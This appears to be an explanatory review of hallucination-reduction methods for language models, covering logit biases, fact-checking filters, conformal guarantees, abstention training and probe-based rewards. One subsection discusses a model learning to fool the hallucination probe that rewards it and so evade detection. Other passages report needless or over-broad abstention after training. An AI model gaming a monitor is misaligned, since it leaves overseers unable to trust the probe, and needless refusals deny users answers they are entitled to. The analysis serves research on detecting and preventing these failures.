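*Toroidal Logit Bias for Hallucination Reduction in Large Language Models*, a February 2026 preprint from Paraxiom Research, reported 40% fewer errors for a Qwen model and 15.4% fewer for OLMo on 100 prompts. On the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, the bias improved 46 of Qwen's answers and worsened 32, a net gain of 14 answers, or 1.7 percentage points. If the bias had no real effect, each of the 78 changes would be equally likely to help or hurt, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 14% of the time (p = 0.14, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance).

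Cormier later reported gains of 0.2 to 2.8 points on four models and called them consistent. In March 2026, Cormier published a replication on four models and three benchmarks and concluded that the bias does not significantly reduce hallucination.

In the closest repeat of the original test, which used 200 questions, Qwen 7B's share of true and informative answers fell from 76.5% to 74.5% (p = 0.22). That p-value would result if one answer improved and five got worse, so the bias probably changed very few answers. In another test, which varied the bias strength, a strength of 0.3 had no effect, while strengths of 5 or more produced hallucinations in 75% to 96% of answers. Cormier explains that at practical strengths the bias is too small to change which token is most probable.

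A plain instruction to answer concisely and truthfully reduced hallucination by 14 points. Cormier had combined this instruction with the bias in a larger system, and now attributes the benefit to the instruction. The 14-point reduction also needs repeating, because it was borderline (p = 0.05) and one of several comparisons.

### How the false start happened

The OLMo result came from trying 100 settings on the test questions and reporting a good one. Suppose none of the settings has any real effect, but each changes 10 of 100 answers at random. A typical setting would gain or lose about 3 correct answers, but the best of 100 independent settings would gain about 8. Similar settings give similar answers, so the best one's gain would be smaller in practice. But the reported 15.4% reduction may reflect only two answers, since a fall from 13 errors to 11 is that large.

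Searching over many settings also makes p-values misleading. Among 100 useless settings, about five should pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. A developer can avoid both problems by choosing the setting on one set of questions and testing it once on another. The same caution applies to the settings chosen for Nullu and for Noël's spectral detectors.

In the four-model test, Qwen 7B also judged its own answers. A model that has learned a myth may both repeat it and mark it as true, which is a particular problem on TruthfulQA. This would inflate the scores both with and without the bias, so it would not necessarily create a difference between them. Cormier attributes the small gains to the judge's inconsistency, which is a more likely cause. If a judge sometimes changes its verdict on the same answer, some answers will seem to improve or get worse even when their quality is the same.

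The tests were also too small. To see how many questions a test needs, count each question as +1 if the filter corrects the answer, −1 if it spoils it, and 0 if nothing changes. If a share d of the questions change, the average over n questions has a standard error of about √(d/n). For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain g at the 0.05 threshold, the gain must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives:

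n = 7.85 × d / g²

On TruthfulQA, the bias changed 78 of 817 answers, so d is 0.0955. At that rate, confirming a 2-point gain takes about 1,900 questions (7.85 × 0.0955 / 0.02²), more than twice as many as TruthfulQA contains. The table applies the same formula to other test sizes.

| Questions | Smallest gain with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 100 | 8.7 points |
| 200 | 6.1 points |
| 817 | 3.0 points |
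| 1,900 | 2.0 points |

A filter that changes more answers needs an even larger test. If a steering method changed 30% of answers, confirming the same 2-point gain would take about 5,900 questions. Many reported gains from steering and weight edits are only a few points on a few hundred questions, so a single such test is weak evidence for them.

### A torus in training

Cormier now recommends using the torus during training. The main evidence is an experiment with a two-layer model that takes about four minutes to run on an ordinary processor. Cormier weakened attention between positions far apart on the torus and measured how often the model's predictions drifted. The drift rate was 0.006 with the torus, 0.010 with normal attention and 0.167 with randomly restricted attention.

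The training sequences in Cormier's experiment were designed so that valid continuations were neighbours on the torus. A restriction that matches this pattern should beat a random one that hides it, so the gap between them does not prove Cormier's claim that the topology matters. The experiment also contained no facts, so it could not measure hallucination.

*The Toroidal Geometry of LLM Representations* (2026), a later study from the same project, tested a language model on TruthfulQA. Preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, raised the multiple-choice score MC1 from 0.278 to 0.486. Adding the torus to the training lowered MC1 to 0.468 and a second score, MC2, from 0.554 to 0.531. The study presents the torus version as a 19-point gain over the untrained baseline, but preference training alone gained 21 points.

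## How well do filters that check the finished text work?

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that one of the best current checkers catches about 77% of the claims that a source does not support and wrongly rejects about 18% of the claims that it does support. Such filters need only the finished text from the model, so they work on models whose weights are secret. Because they consult a source, they can also supply facts the model never learned. But the source may be wrong, and when hallucinations are rare, most of the answers a filter blocks are good.

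### Checking claim by claim

Most filters of this kind work in four steps. First, a language model splits the answer into claims that can be checked separately. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one sentence becomes two claims, that Paris is the capital of France and that Paris was founded in the 3rd century BC. Each claim has to make sense alone, so the model also replaces words such as "it" with a name.

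Second, the program finds evidence in the user's document, a database or the web. Third, it scores how well the evidence supports each claim, using either a language model or an entailment model, which is a small classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The Grounding Probes described earlier do this step with an observer model's hidden states. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that on biographies, an entailment model with 184 million weights matched or beat the language models they tried, using less than a hundredth of the computation. Fourth, the program deletes the claims that fail, rewrites them, or blocks the whole answer.

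### Scores on a shared benchmark

The usual test of the third step is LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven collections of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a given document. Its score is balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) defines as the average of the share of supported claims the checker keeps and the share of unsupported claims it catches, so guessing scores 50%.

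| Checker | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, given only instructions | 75.3% |
| MiniCheck-7B, a specialised model | 77.4% |
| ThinknCheck-1B (April 2026) | 78.1% |
| nimble-v4-max (November 2026) | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore (November 2026) | 79.5% |

The best score has risen by only about two points since MiniCheck-7B, even though nimble-v4-max has 27 billion weights, nearly four times as many. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a checker that scores nearly as well with a seventh of MiniCheck's weights. It writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and without that step its score falls to 57.5%. A checker with a good average on LLM-AggreFact may still do badly on a new subject. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, MiniCheck scored 50.0%, no better than guessing, and ThinknCheck scored 64.7%.

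GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson sell, asks two commercial models questions about each part of a claim. It consults a third unless both confidently find the claim supported, and it accepts a finding of contradiction only when two models agree. One of the three models, used alone, kept 89% of supported claims and caught 67% of unsupported ones. The combination kept 82% and caught 77%, so its main effect is to reject more claims of both kinds.

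The strictness helped most on news summaries of several sentences, where typically one detail was wrong, such as a time or which side did what. The combination caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, compared with 21 for the single model, often because it read the summary one sentence at a time. It did worse on claims from Wikipedia, keeping 71% of the supported ones, compared with 88% for the single model. In a sample of its errors on these claims, it had mostly rejected fair paraphrases or claims with a trivial detail missing. A rule that compared the numbers in a claim with those in its source rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones.

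### When the source is wrong or incomplete

These results describe a best case, where good evidence is already available. LLM-AggreFact supplies the document that the text is checked against and assumes that the document is true. Hobbs and Hinson turned off their system's web search for the test, and Chen and colleagues assumed that the search always finds enough to answer the question.

A checker compares a claim with a page, so a false claim counts as supported if the page makes the same error, and a true claim counts as unsupported if the page omits it. At GauntletScore's average rates, a checker would pass 82% of those false claims and flag 77% of those true ones. A checker that compared claims with the page more accurately would make both mistakes more often.

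Incomplete sources can make the checker reject more true claims, even when everything in the sources is correct. Suppose an answer makes 100 true claims and the retrieved pages support 80 of them. At the same rates, the checker would reject about 14 of the 80 and 15 of the other 20, or about 30 in total, compared with 18 if the pages supported all 100. Such gaps are probably common, since models in HalluHard often could not open the full text of the papers they cited.

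A language model used as a checker may also rely on what it learned in training instead of the source. This can help it accept a true claim that the source omits, but it also reintroduces the errors the source was supposed to prevent. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) tests checkers by removing evidence, and notes that most studies only prompt a model to check claims, without training it to base its verdicts on the evidence.

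### When most flags are false alarms

A better filter might still catch 80% of the errors but wrongly flag only 10% of the good answers. On the earlier 1,000 answers, 50 of them false, it would stop 40 errors and 95 good answers, so only 30% of its flags would be right. The table applies the same filter to a worse model and a better one.

| False answers in 1,000 | Errors stopped | Good answers stopped | Share of flags that are right | Errors among the answers let through |
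|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 70 | 77% | 8.7% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 0.2% |

The filter has the same accuracy in every row, but it becomes harder to justify as the model improves. It blocks 2.4 good answers for each false one it catches when the model gives 50 false answers, and this rises to 12 when the model gives only 10.

About 8% of the 16,371 claims in the RAGTruth part of LLM-AggreFact are unsupported. At the published rates, GauntletScore flags about 3,430 claims, a third of them correctly. The single model flags about 2,100, nearly half of them correctly. GauntletScore catches about 150 more unsupported claims but rejects nearly 1,200 more supported ones, or about eight for each extra catch. It still has the higher balanced accuracy, 87.8% against 85.8%, because that measure gives equal weight to the share of unsupported claims caught and the share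 of supported claims accepted, however rare unsupported claims are.

### Filtering with a guarantee

A threshold chosen by hand gives no assurance about what gets through. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to choose one so that the filtered answer contains no false claim with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that makes few assumptions about the model it is applied to. It has five steps:

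1. Collect answers to n typical questions, split them into claims, and have people label each claim true or false.
2. Give every claim a confidence score. Mohri and Hashimoto's best one generated five more answers to the same question and counted how many contained the claim.
3. For each answer, note the score of its highest-scoring false claim. Keeping only claims above that score would make the answer fully correct. If the answer has no false claims, the safe threshold is 0.
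4. Sort the n safe thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the acceptable chance of an error, so a 90% target means α = 0.1.
5. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above this threshold.

Suppose nine labelled answers have safe thresholds of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A new answer contains five claims that score 0.95, 0.8, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.3.

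| Target | Position | Threshold | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6th | 0.5 | 4 of 5 |
| 70% | 7th | 0.6 | 3 of 5 |
| 80% | 8th | 0.7 | 2 of 5 |
| 90% | 9th | 0.9 | 1 of 5 |
| 95% | 10th | none | 0 of 5 |

The 95% target calls for a tenth labelled answer, and there are only nine, so the filter has to delete everything.

The guarantee works because the new answer has its own unknown safe threshold. If the new answer resembles the labelled ones, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. In that case, a cut-off of 0.7 removes every false claim.

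This reasoning assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled answers and the new one is equally likely. The assumption holds when questions are drawn at random from one unchanging stream, but it can fail when the model, subject or users change.

When the correctness target is high, a few false claims with high scores determine the threshold. One false claim with a score of 0.9 in the labelled data can raise the threshold enough to remove most of the content from every later answer. Mohri and Hashimoto's score has this problem when a model repeats an error in every sample, because the error gets a high score if all five extra answers contain it.

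### How much the guarantee deletes

| Study and answers | Share of answers with no false claim | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto, GPT-4 biographies | about 25% → 80% | about half |
| Mohri and Hashimoto, questions typed into Google | up by about 15 points, from just over 75% | about a quarter |
| Mohri and Hashimoto, mathematics problems | up by about 15 points, from 75% | about 10% |
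| Cherian and colleagues, medical questions, original score | 90% target | 76% |
| Cherian and colleagues, medical questions, improved score | 90% target | 61% |
| Cherian and colleagues, medical questions, flexible target | 50% to 85%, depending on the question | at most 30% for most answers |

The last three rows come from *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024). Cherian and colleagues first trained a better score by combining four existing ones. They then let the target vary so that most answers kept at least 70% of their claims. In one example, GPT-3.5 explained how often people need a shingles vaccine. A 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer and a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it, so a patient might reasonably want neither.

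Some of the deleted claims were false, so these shares overstate the loss. But the scores do not identify false claims well. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared six scores on three open models, measuring the share of flagged claims that were false, averaged over thresholds. Random flagging gave 14% to 19%. The best score gave 24% to 37%, so most of the claims it would delete were true.

An empty answer also counts as fully correct, since it contains no false claims. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how often the filter left any text and whether that text still answered the question. At high correctness targets, many answers were empty or said too little to be useful.

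*IntroConformal* (2026), a version for vision-language models, gives a weaker guarantee, limiting only the average share of false claims among those it keeps. An answer with one false claim in 20 would fail Mohri and Hashimoto's test, but its share of false claims would be only 5%. This weaker guarantee should let more of the answer through, including some errors.

### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee holds only on average across questions. When Rubashevskii and colleagues set one threshold for answers about inventions and landmarks together, it was too strict for inventions and too lax for landmarks, although the combined rate was on target. Their remedy is to predict from the prompt how strict the threshold needs to be and rescale the scores to match. More worryingly, Cherian and colleagues found that filtered biographies were less likely to be correct when the person was probably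 rare in the training data, and these are the people a model is most likely to be wrong about.

The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labelled answers, and a developer has only one set. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers per subject and repeatedly split them in half, using 25 to set the threshold and 25 to test it. The share of fully correct answers typically varied by about nine points from split to split, so a developer aiming for 80% could easily get 71%. Some of that variation comes from testing on only 25 answers.

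Chen and colleagues deliberately violated exchangeability. When they set the threshold with Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 answers and applied it to answers from a small open model, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. In another test, they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones, and that share fell sharply. Adding false claims to the labelled data in the same proportion restored the guarantee, but the filter then left many more answers empty. A developer would also have to know that proportion in advance.

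### Comparing the meanings of question, source and answer

Geometric checkers avoid claims altogether. They run the question, the source and the answer through a sentence encoder and compare the angles between the resulting vectors. Marin (2025), in *Semantic Grounding Index*, divides the angle between answer and question by the angle between answer and source:

SGI = θ(answer, question) / θ(answer, source)

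If an answer lies 60° from the question and 40° from the source, the index is 1.5, which suggests that the answer drew on the source. Swapping the angles gives 0.67, which suggests that the answer mostly restates the question. Across five encoders, the AUROC on HaluEval's questions ranged from 0.78 to 0.82. It was highest for long answers, at 0.89.

The source contributes little to this result. In all five encoders, the angle between the answer and the question alone separated good answers from hallucinated ones better than the full index did. Marín's later taxonomy reports the same pattern on HaluEval, where plain similarity between question and answer had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with about 0.81 for the index. The index may reflect HaluEval's format, since many of the false answers are full sentences, which tend to repeat words from the question. Even among the tenth of answers with the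 highest index, about 65% were hallucinated.

The angle between a text and its source can't reliably show whether a date is right. Training places texts close together when they have similar words and topics, whether or not they are true. Suppose the source gives a treaty's date as 1820. A correct paraphrase might lie 20° from the source, while a copy of the source sentence with the year changed to 1910 might lie 5° away. Any threshold that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the wrong year. In Marín's example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" are geometrically about equally good answers to a question about Australia's capital. Marín calls this limit a working hypothesis that lacks a general proof, although Groundlens, the project that distributes the method, calls it a theorem.

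Marín also had one person answer 212 questions from memory, then tested whether each false answer lay further from the question than a correct one. In subjects such as programming, where answers follow a template, the false answer was further away 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In subjects where the person had invented a mechanism, it was further away 88% of the time. For example, the person might explain the gene-editing tool CRISPR by describing protein folding, which brings in vocabulary from another topic.

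*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) measured how often filters wrongly flag correct text when their thresholds are set to catch about 95% of hallucinations. The first four rows below show results for a mixture of embedding, entailment and word-similarity scores.

| Checker and test | Hallucinations caught | Good answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture, answers swapped between questions | 96% | 0% |
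| Mixture, WikiBio (GPT-3 biographies) | 97% | 50% |
| Mixture, RAGTruth | 95% | 88% |
| Mixture, HaluEval | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge, HaluEval | 67% | 7% |

The mixture works perfectly when the false answer belongs to a different question, but it is useless when the false answer stays on topic. GPT-4o-mini caught only 67% of false answers, which is an easier target. But when Sinha relaxed the embedding threshold to catch the same share, the embedding filter still flagged about 78% of good answers. A language model can notice that two dates differ.

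Geometry may still help such a judge. In *Geometry-Aware Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Vamshi, Bhatnagar and Yang (2026) used hidden states to choose the two worked examples shown to a model before it judged an answer. In most of their tests, this gave better accuracy than other ways of choosing the examples.

### What should happen to a flagged answer?

Blocking the whole answer whenever one claim fails is the simplest response, but it discards the most correct text. If a checker keeps 82% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, an answer with ten supported claims has only a 14% chance of passing every check, so most long, correct answers would be blocked.

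Deleting only the failed claims preserves more, but it can change the meaning of the rest. Suppose an answer says that two drugs are safe together except for people with kidney disease. If the filter deletes the exception because the source doesn't mention it, the remaining sentence becomes dangerous for them. In a proof, deleting one step leaves later steps without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore aims to keep a set of claims that is coherent as well as factual. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the method requires information about which claims depend on which, and that this is often unavailable.

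A system's response to a flagged claim should depend on why the claim was flagged. The checker in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, but its filter treats the last three alike. A system could instead search again when a claim is unverifiable and correct the claim when the source contradicts it. Any rewritten text needs another check, because a language model writes it. Even joining the surviving claims into a paragraph risks adding errors. Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee assumes that this step adds nothing, and they suggest showing users the list of claims as well.

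A second checker can also review the answers that the first one flags. In the example with 50 false answers, suppose the second checker has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. If the system blocks only the answers that both flag, it stops 32 false answers instead of 40, and it blocks about 10 good answers instead of 95. Real checkers often misjudge the same claims, so the benefit would be smaller.

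People can also review the flagged answers, so that most false alarms only cause delays. At five minutes each, the 135 flagged answers would take about 11 hours to review, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000. The reviewers would never see the 10 errors that the filter missed. Groundlens recommends using its geometric scores this way and describes them as "verification triage, not truth detection". But Hobbs and Hinson warn that false flags take up experts' time and lead them to ignore the checker, and in this example 70% of the flags are false.

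Review suits an agent that is about to install a package or send money, because a short delay usually does less harm than a mistake. Someone asking a chatbot a question usually has no reviewer available, so the system could instead show the doubtful claim with a note that the source does not confirm it. All 95 good answers would stay readable, but the 40 errors would too, so the benefit depends on whether people heed the note.

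## Does training models to abstain work better than filtering them?

Training a small model to abstain can cut its wrong answers by more than half, usually with a much smaller loss of correct ones. No published study seems to compare this training with a spectral filter on the same model. In the closest test, which used ordinary probes, filtering alone removed about 31% of the model's hallucinations, training alone removed 10%, and both together removed 58%.

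### Scoring with a stated threshold

To stop benchmarks from rewarding guesses, Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each benchmark question: answer only if you are more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its average score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

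This is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model needs three right answers to make up for one wrong one.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score of a guess that is 60% likely to be right | The same at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 version of the paper gives the cost at t = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. With a cost of 2, guessing would pay above 67%.)

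Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the SAT used them, and the net score on AA-Omniscience uses the penalty for t = 0.5. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the threshold. Without a stated threshold, harsher penalties favor more cautious models, and developers will argue over which penalty is fair. With one, answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds t is the best policy at every threshold. They also want the rule in mainstream tests such as SWE-bench, which grades software fixes, because a separate hallucination test does little to change what developers compete on.

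### Rewarding abstention

The same scoring can train a model through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and adjusts its weights so that higher-scoring answers become more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the rule for t = 0.5.

The training method has the model write a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose one of eight answers is correct (+1), five are wrong (−1) and two are abstentions (0). The average is −0.5, so the abstentions score above average and become more likely. If five were correct and one wrong, the average would be 0.5 and abstaining would become less likely. Training therefore favours abstention when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. If abstentions also scored −1, training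 would treat them the same as errors, and in the experiments a reward of that kind soon eliminated them.

Wei and colleagues trained two small models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives average results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. I-don't-know tuning trains the model to answer "I don't know" to every training question that it failed in all 256 attempts.

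| | Wrong, from memory | Correct, from memory | Wrong, with documents | Correct, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 53.1 | 32.1 | 54.1 | 37.7 |
| Training on reference answers | 75.2 | 24.8 | 58.9 | 41.1 |
| I-don't-know tuning | 33.5 | 19.9 | 48.8 | 40.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, abstentions score −1 | 63.3 | 36.7 | 47.7 | 52.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, abstentions score 0 | 20.5 | 31.0 | 18.8 | 44.4 |

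When Llama answered from memory, the last method removed about 33 wrong answers and only one correct answer per 100 questions. Retrieval without training gave Llama more correct answers but did not reduce its wrong ones, because it abstained less often when it had documents. The other model, Qwen2.5-7B, became much more cautious after training. When answering from memory, it abstained on 69% of questions, and its share of correct answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

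Wei and colleagues say the trained model abstains because it recognises what it does not know, not because it is too cautious. They cite its results on hard questions that almost no method got right, where it abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong 15.5% of the time. But an abstention is needless only if the model could have answered the question. Llama answered 6 to 8 fewer questions per 100 correctly than it did in the version that scored abstentions as errors, so some of its abstentions were probably needless.

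Abstention can also spread to tasks where it isn't wanted. After I-don't-know tuning, the model abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K's arithmetic problems, and the share it solved fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The version trained with reinforcement learning abstained on only 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

#### Choosing how cautious to be

Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining. Setting it to 0.5 gives the rule for t = 0.75 on a different scale, since halving the scores 1, 0 and −3 and adding 0.5 gives 1, 0.5 and −1. Comparing scores with the group's average cancels this change of scale. The results below, in percent, are for Llama on CRAG with documents.

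| Score for abstaining | A guess pays above | Wrong | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 26.9 | 57.7 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 19.4 | 56.6 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 15.8 | 50.5 | 33.7 |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% removed 3.6 wrong answers and 6.1 correct ones per 100 questions. About 63% of the removed answers were therefore correct, which is below the 75% that the stricter rule requires for answering. This is a rough comparison between two separately trained models, but it suggests that the reward sets the level of caution roughly as intended.

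Wei and colleagues conclude that a score of 0 for abstaining works best. But they judge models by correct answers minus wrong ones, which favors answering above the same confidence threshold as the reward they prefer. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, the model trained with a score of 0.5 for abstaining would do better, at 3.1 against −1.6 for the model trained with 0.

### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

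When a model abstains, the user can't choose whether to risk a wrong answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) instead trains a model to state its confidence, q, with each answer. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. For an answer that is 60% likely to be right, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%. When the stated confidence matches the true probability p, the average reward is p², so the model also gets a higher reward for answers that are more likely to be right.

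*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the squared penalty matters. A logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, would also encourage honest confidence but could make deliberate errors worthwhile. Under that penalty, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average, while a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0. Under the squared penalty, the honest answer earns 0.09 on average and is the better choice.

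*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this reward and uses the confidence a model expresses while it reasons. In both methods, a filter can apply any threshold to the trained confidence, as it would to a detector's score.

### Unfaithful answers

Abstention is less necessary when the facts are in the model's input. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a system that compresses long records of users' behaviour and answers questions about them. During training, a reward model checked answers against the uncompressed record for fabrication, omissions, wrong times and faulty reasoning, and scored their completeness. On 1,000 test questions, the share of answers containing a fabrication fell from 33.5% to 4.5%, and the share that was fully correct rose from 56% to 90%. Completeness stayed close to 91.5%, though missed or incomplete answers became slightly more common.

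A different, stronger language model graded the test, and its grades agreed reasonably well with people's. The training rewarded the same qualities that the test measured, on the same kind of record, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle a legal document. Still, the training greatly increased correct answers as well as reducing errors, and a filter that only withholds answers can't add correct ones.

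### A probe as the source of the reward

Checking long answers for training is expensive, because each claim may need a web search. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes on a model's hidden states to supply the reward instead. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and trained Google's Gemma-3-12B. The method has four steps:

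1. One probe finds the factual claims in a long answer, and another estimates whether each is hallucinated. Both learned from labels by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the program asks Gemma in a separate conversation to keep, retract or correct it.
3. Two more probes score the retraction or correction. The reward multiplies this score by marks for clear writing and staying on topic.
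4. Reinforcement learning updates Gemma's weights to make high-scoring retractions and corrections more likely.

The probes cost about $3,800 in computing for the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

When the system is in use, Gemma writes up to 32 retractions or corrections for each flagged claim. The probes help choose one, and the program inserts it into the answer before Gemma continues. For every 100 hallucinated claims the original Gemma would make, the full system leaves about 42. Training alone removes about 10 of the other 58, and the retractions and corrections themselves remove about 13. The remaining 35 are avoided in the rest of the answer, seemingly because Gemma hallucinates less after its earlier mistakes are corrected.

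Most of the improvement depends on the filter. Untrained Gemma reduced errors by roughly 31% when the same probes selected claims for it to reconsider. The comparison is a little unfair to training, which rewarded Gemma for repairing claims and reduced the errors in its first drafts only as a side effect.

The filter caught only 56% of the hallucinations in the trained model's answers, though 85% of its flags were right. Of the hallucinations the filter caught, Gemma corrected 22%, properly retracted 36%, and mishandled the remaining 42%.

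Training seems to have made the model only slightly less useful. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer without inserted corrections and 59.1 with them, compared with 63.6 before training. Its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by a point or less. But even before this training, Gemma scored only 23.3 on the MATH benchmark in this set-up, while its developer reports 83.8, so these tests may be poor at detecting lost ability.

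#### Does the model learn to fool the probe?

A model rewarded by a probe could learn to score well on the probe without becoming more accurate, and developers could then no longer rely on the probe as a monitor. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it read the trained model's text. The trained model could affect its reward only through the text it wrote, because training did not change how the frozen copy represented a given text.

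The evidence so far suggests that Gemma did not mainly learn to fool the probes. Gemini's assessments, which did not use the probes, showed more successful retractions and corrections as training went on. Fooling the probes would have raised Gemma's reward without this improvement. Prasad and colleagues also ran the reward probes on the trained model's own hidden states, and the success rates hardly changed.

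That second check used one training run and could not detect wording that misleads the probe in both copies. Gemini also supplied the probes' labels, so a mistake it makes consistently would affect both the reward and the test. Training lasted 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might teach the model to evade detection. They also don't report the claim detector's catch rate on the untrained model under the same conditions, so we can't tell whether training made the remaining hallucinations harder to catch.

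*Right Makes Might* (2026) also uses hidden states in training, but to improve reasoning rather than reduce hallucinations. Its geometric method rewards correct attempts at a problem for having similar hidden states. The paper cites a finding that a linear probe can predict a reward almost as well as a full reward model.

### What happens in deployed models

Developers do not always make their models more cautious. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often on AA-Omniscience than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was 0.57 (57 on the benchmark's usual scale), slightly below Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

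A nearly unchanged net score means the extra correct and incorrect answers roughly cancelled out. Suppose a new model attempts 10 more questions in 100 than the old one and gets 5 of those 10 right. Its net score stays the same, but it would fall by 10 points if each error subtracted 3 points instead of 1. Whether Mythos 5.1 is an improvement on this test therefore depends on how harmful its errors are. In Anthropic's automated audit, the model was much less likely than earlier ones to misrepresent files or users' messages, so a model can become more willing to guess at facts while also becoming more faithful to its input.

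In the earlier SimpleQA comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was more cautious than o4-mini. It made far fewer errors and gave only slightly fewer correct answers.

The drawback is greater in long answers. The first three columns below come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, and the last is calculated from them, assuming every claim is either correct or incorrect.

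| | Incorrect share of claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |

The thinking model made about 0.8 fewer incorrect claims per response than o3 and about 0.5 fewer correct ones. The tradeoff was worse for the faster main model, which made 0.4 fewer incorrect claims than GPT-4o but 0.9 fewer correct ones. Judged only by error rates, both models would look like clear improvements.

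OpenAI's later announcements mostly report errors. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records that, in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in medicine, law and finance. The reduction was 37.3% on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same kind of flagged conversation. It reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to repeat the error a user had complained about. The gains are largest when the model reasons least. The evaluation measures whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one, but it doesn't count correct claims, so a shorter or vaguer response could score better. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford say in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of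 Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) that the card does not always explain its evaluations properly.

Another OpenAI test comes closer to measuring whether an agent abstains. The model receives a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is broken. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to leave the problem out of its final message. OpenAI changed both Astra's pretraining data and its grading during reinforcement learning, so we can't attribute the improvement to a reward for abstaining.

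### Comparing training with filters

Wei and colleagues compared prompting, retrieval and several kinds of training on the same models, but did not test a filter on hidden states or weights. Prasad and colleagues tested a probe with and without training, but did not test a spectral method. For other remedies, we can only compare results from different models and questions.

The table shows how many errors each remedy removed and how many correct answers it lost. The accuracy-only baseline is reinforcement learning that scores abstentions as errors. On SimpleQA, the ask-twice filter withholds an answer when a model's two attempts disagree. The spectral row shows results for Noël's detector, which uses five measurements to identify and block suspect tool calls.

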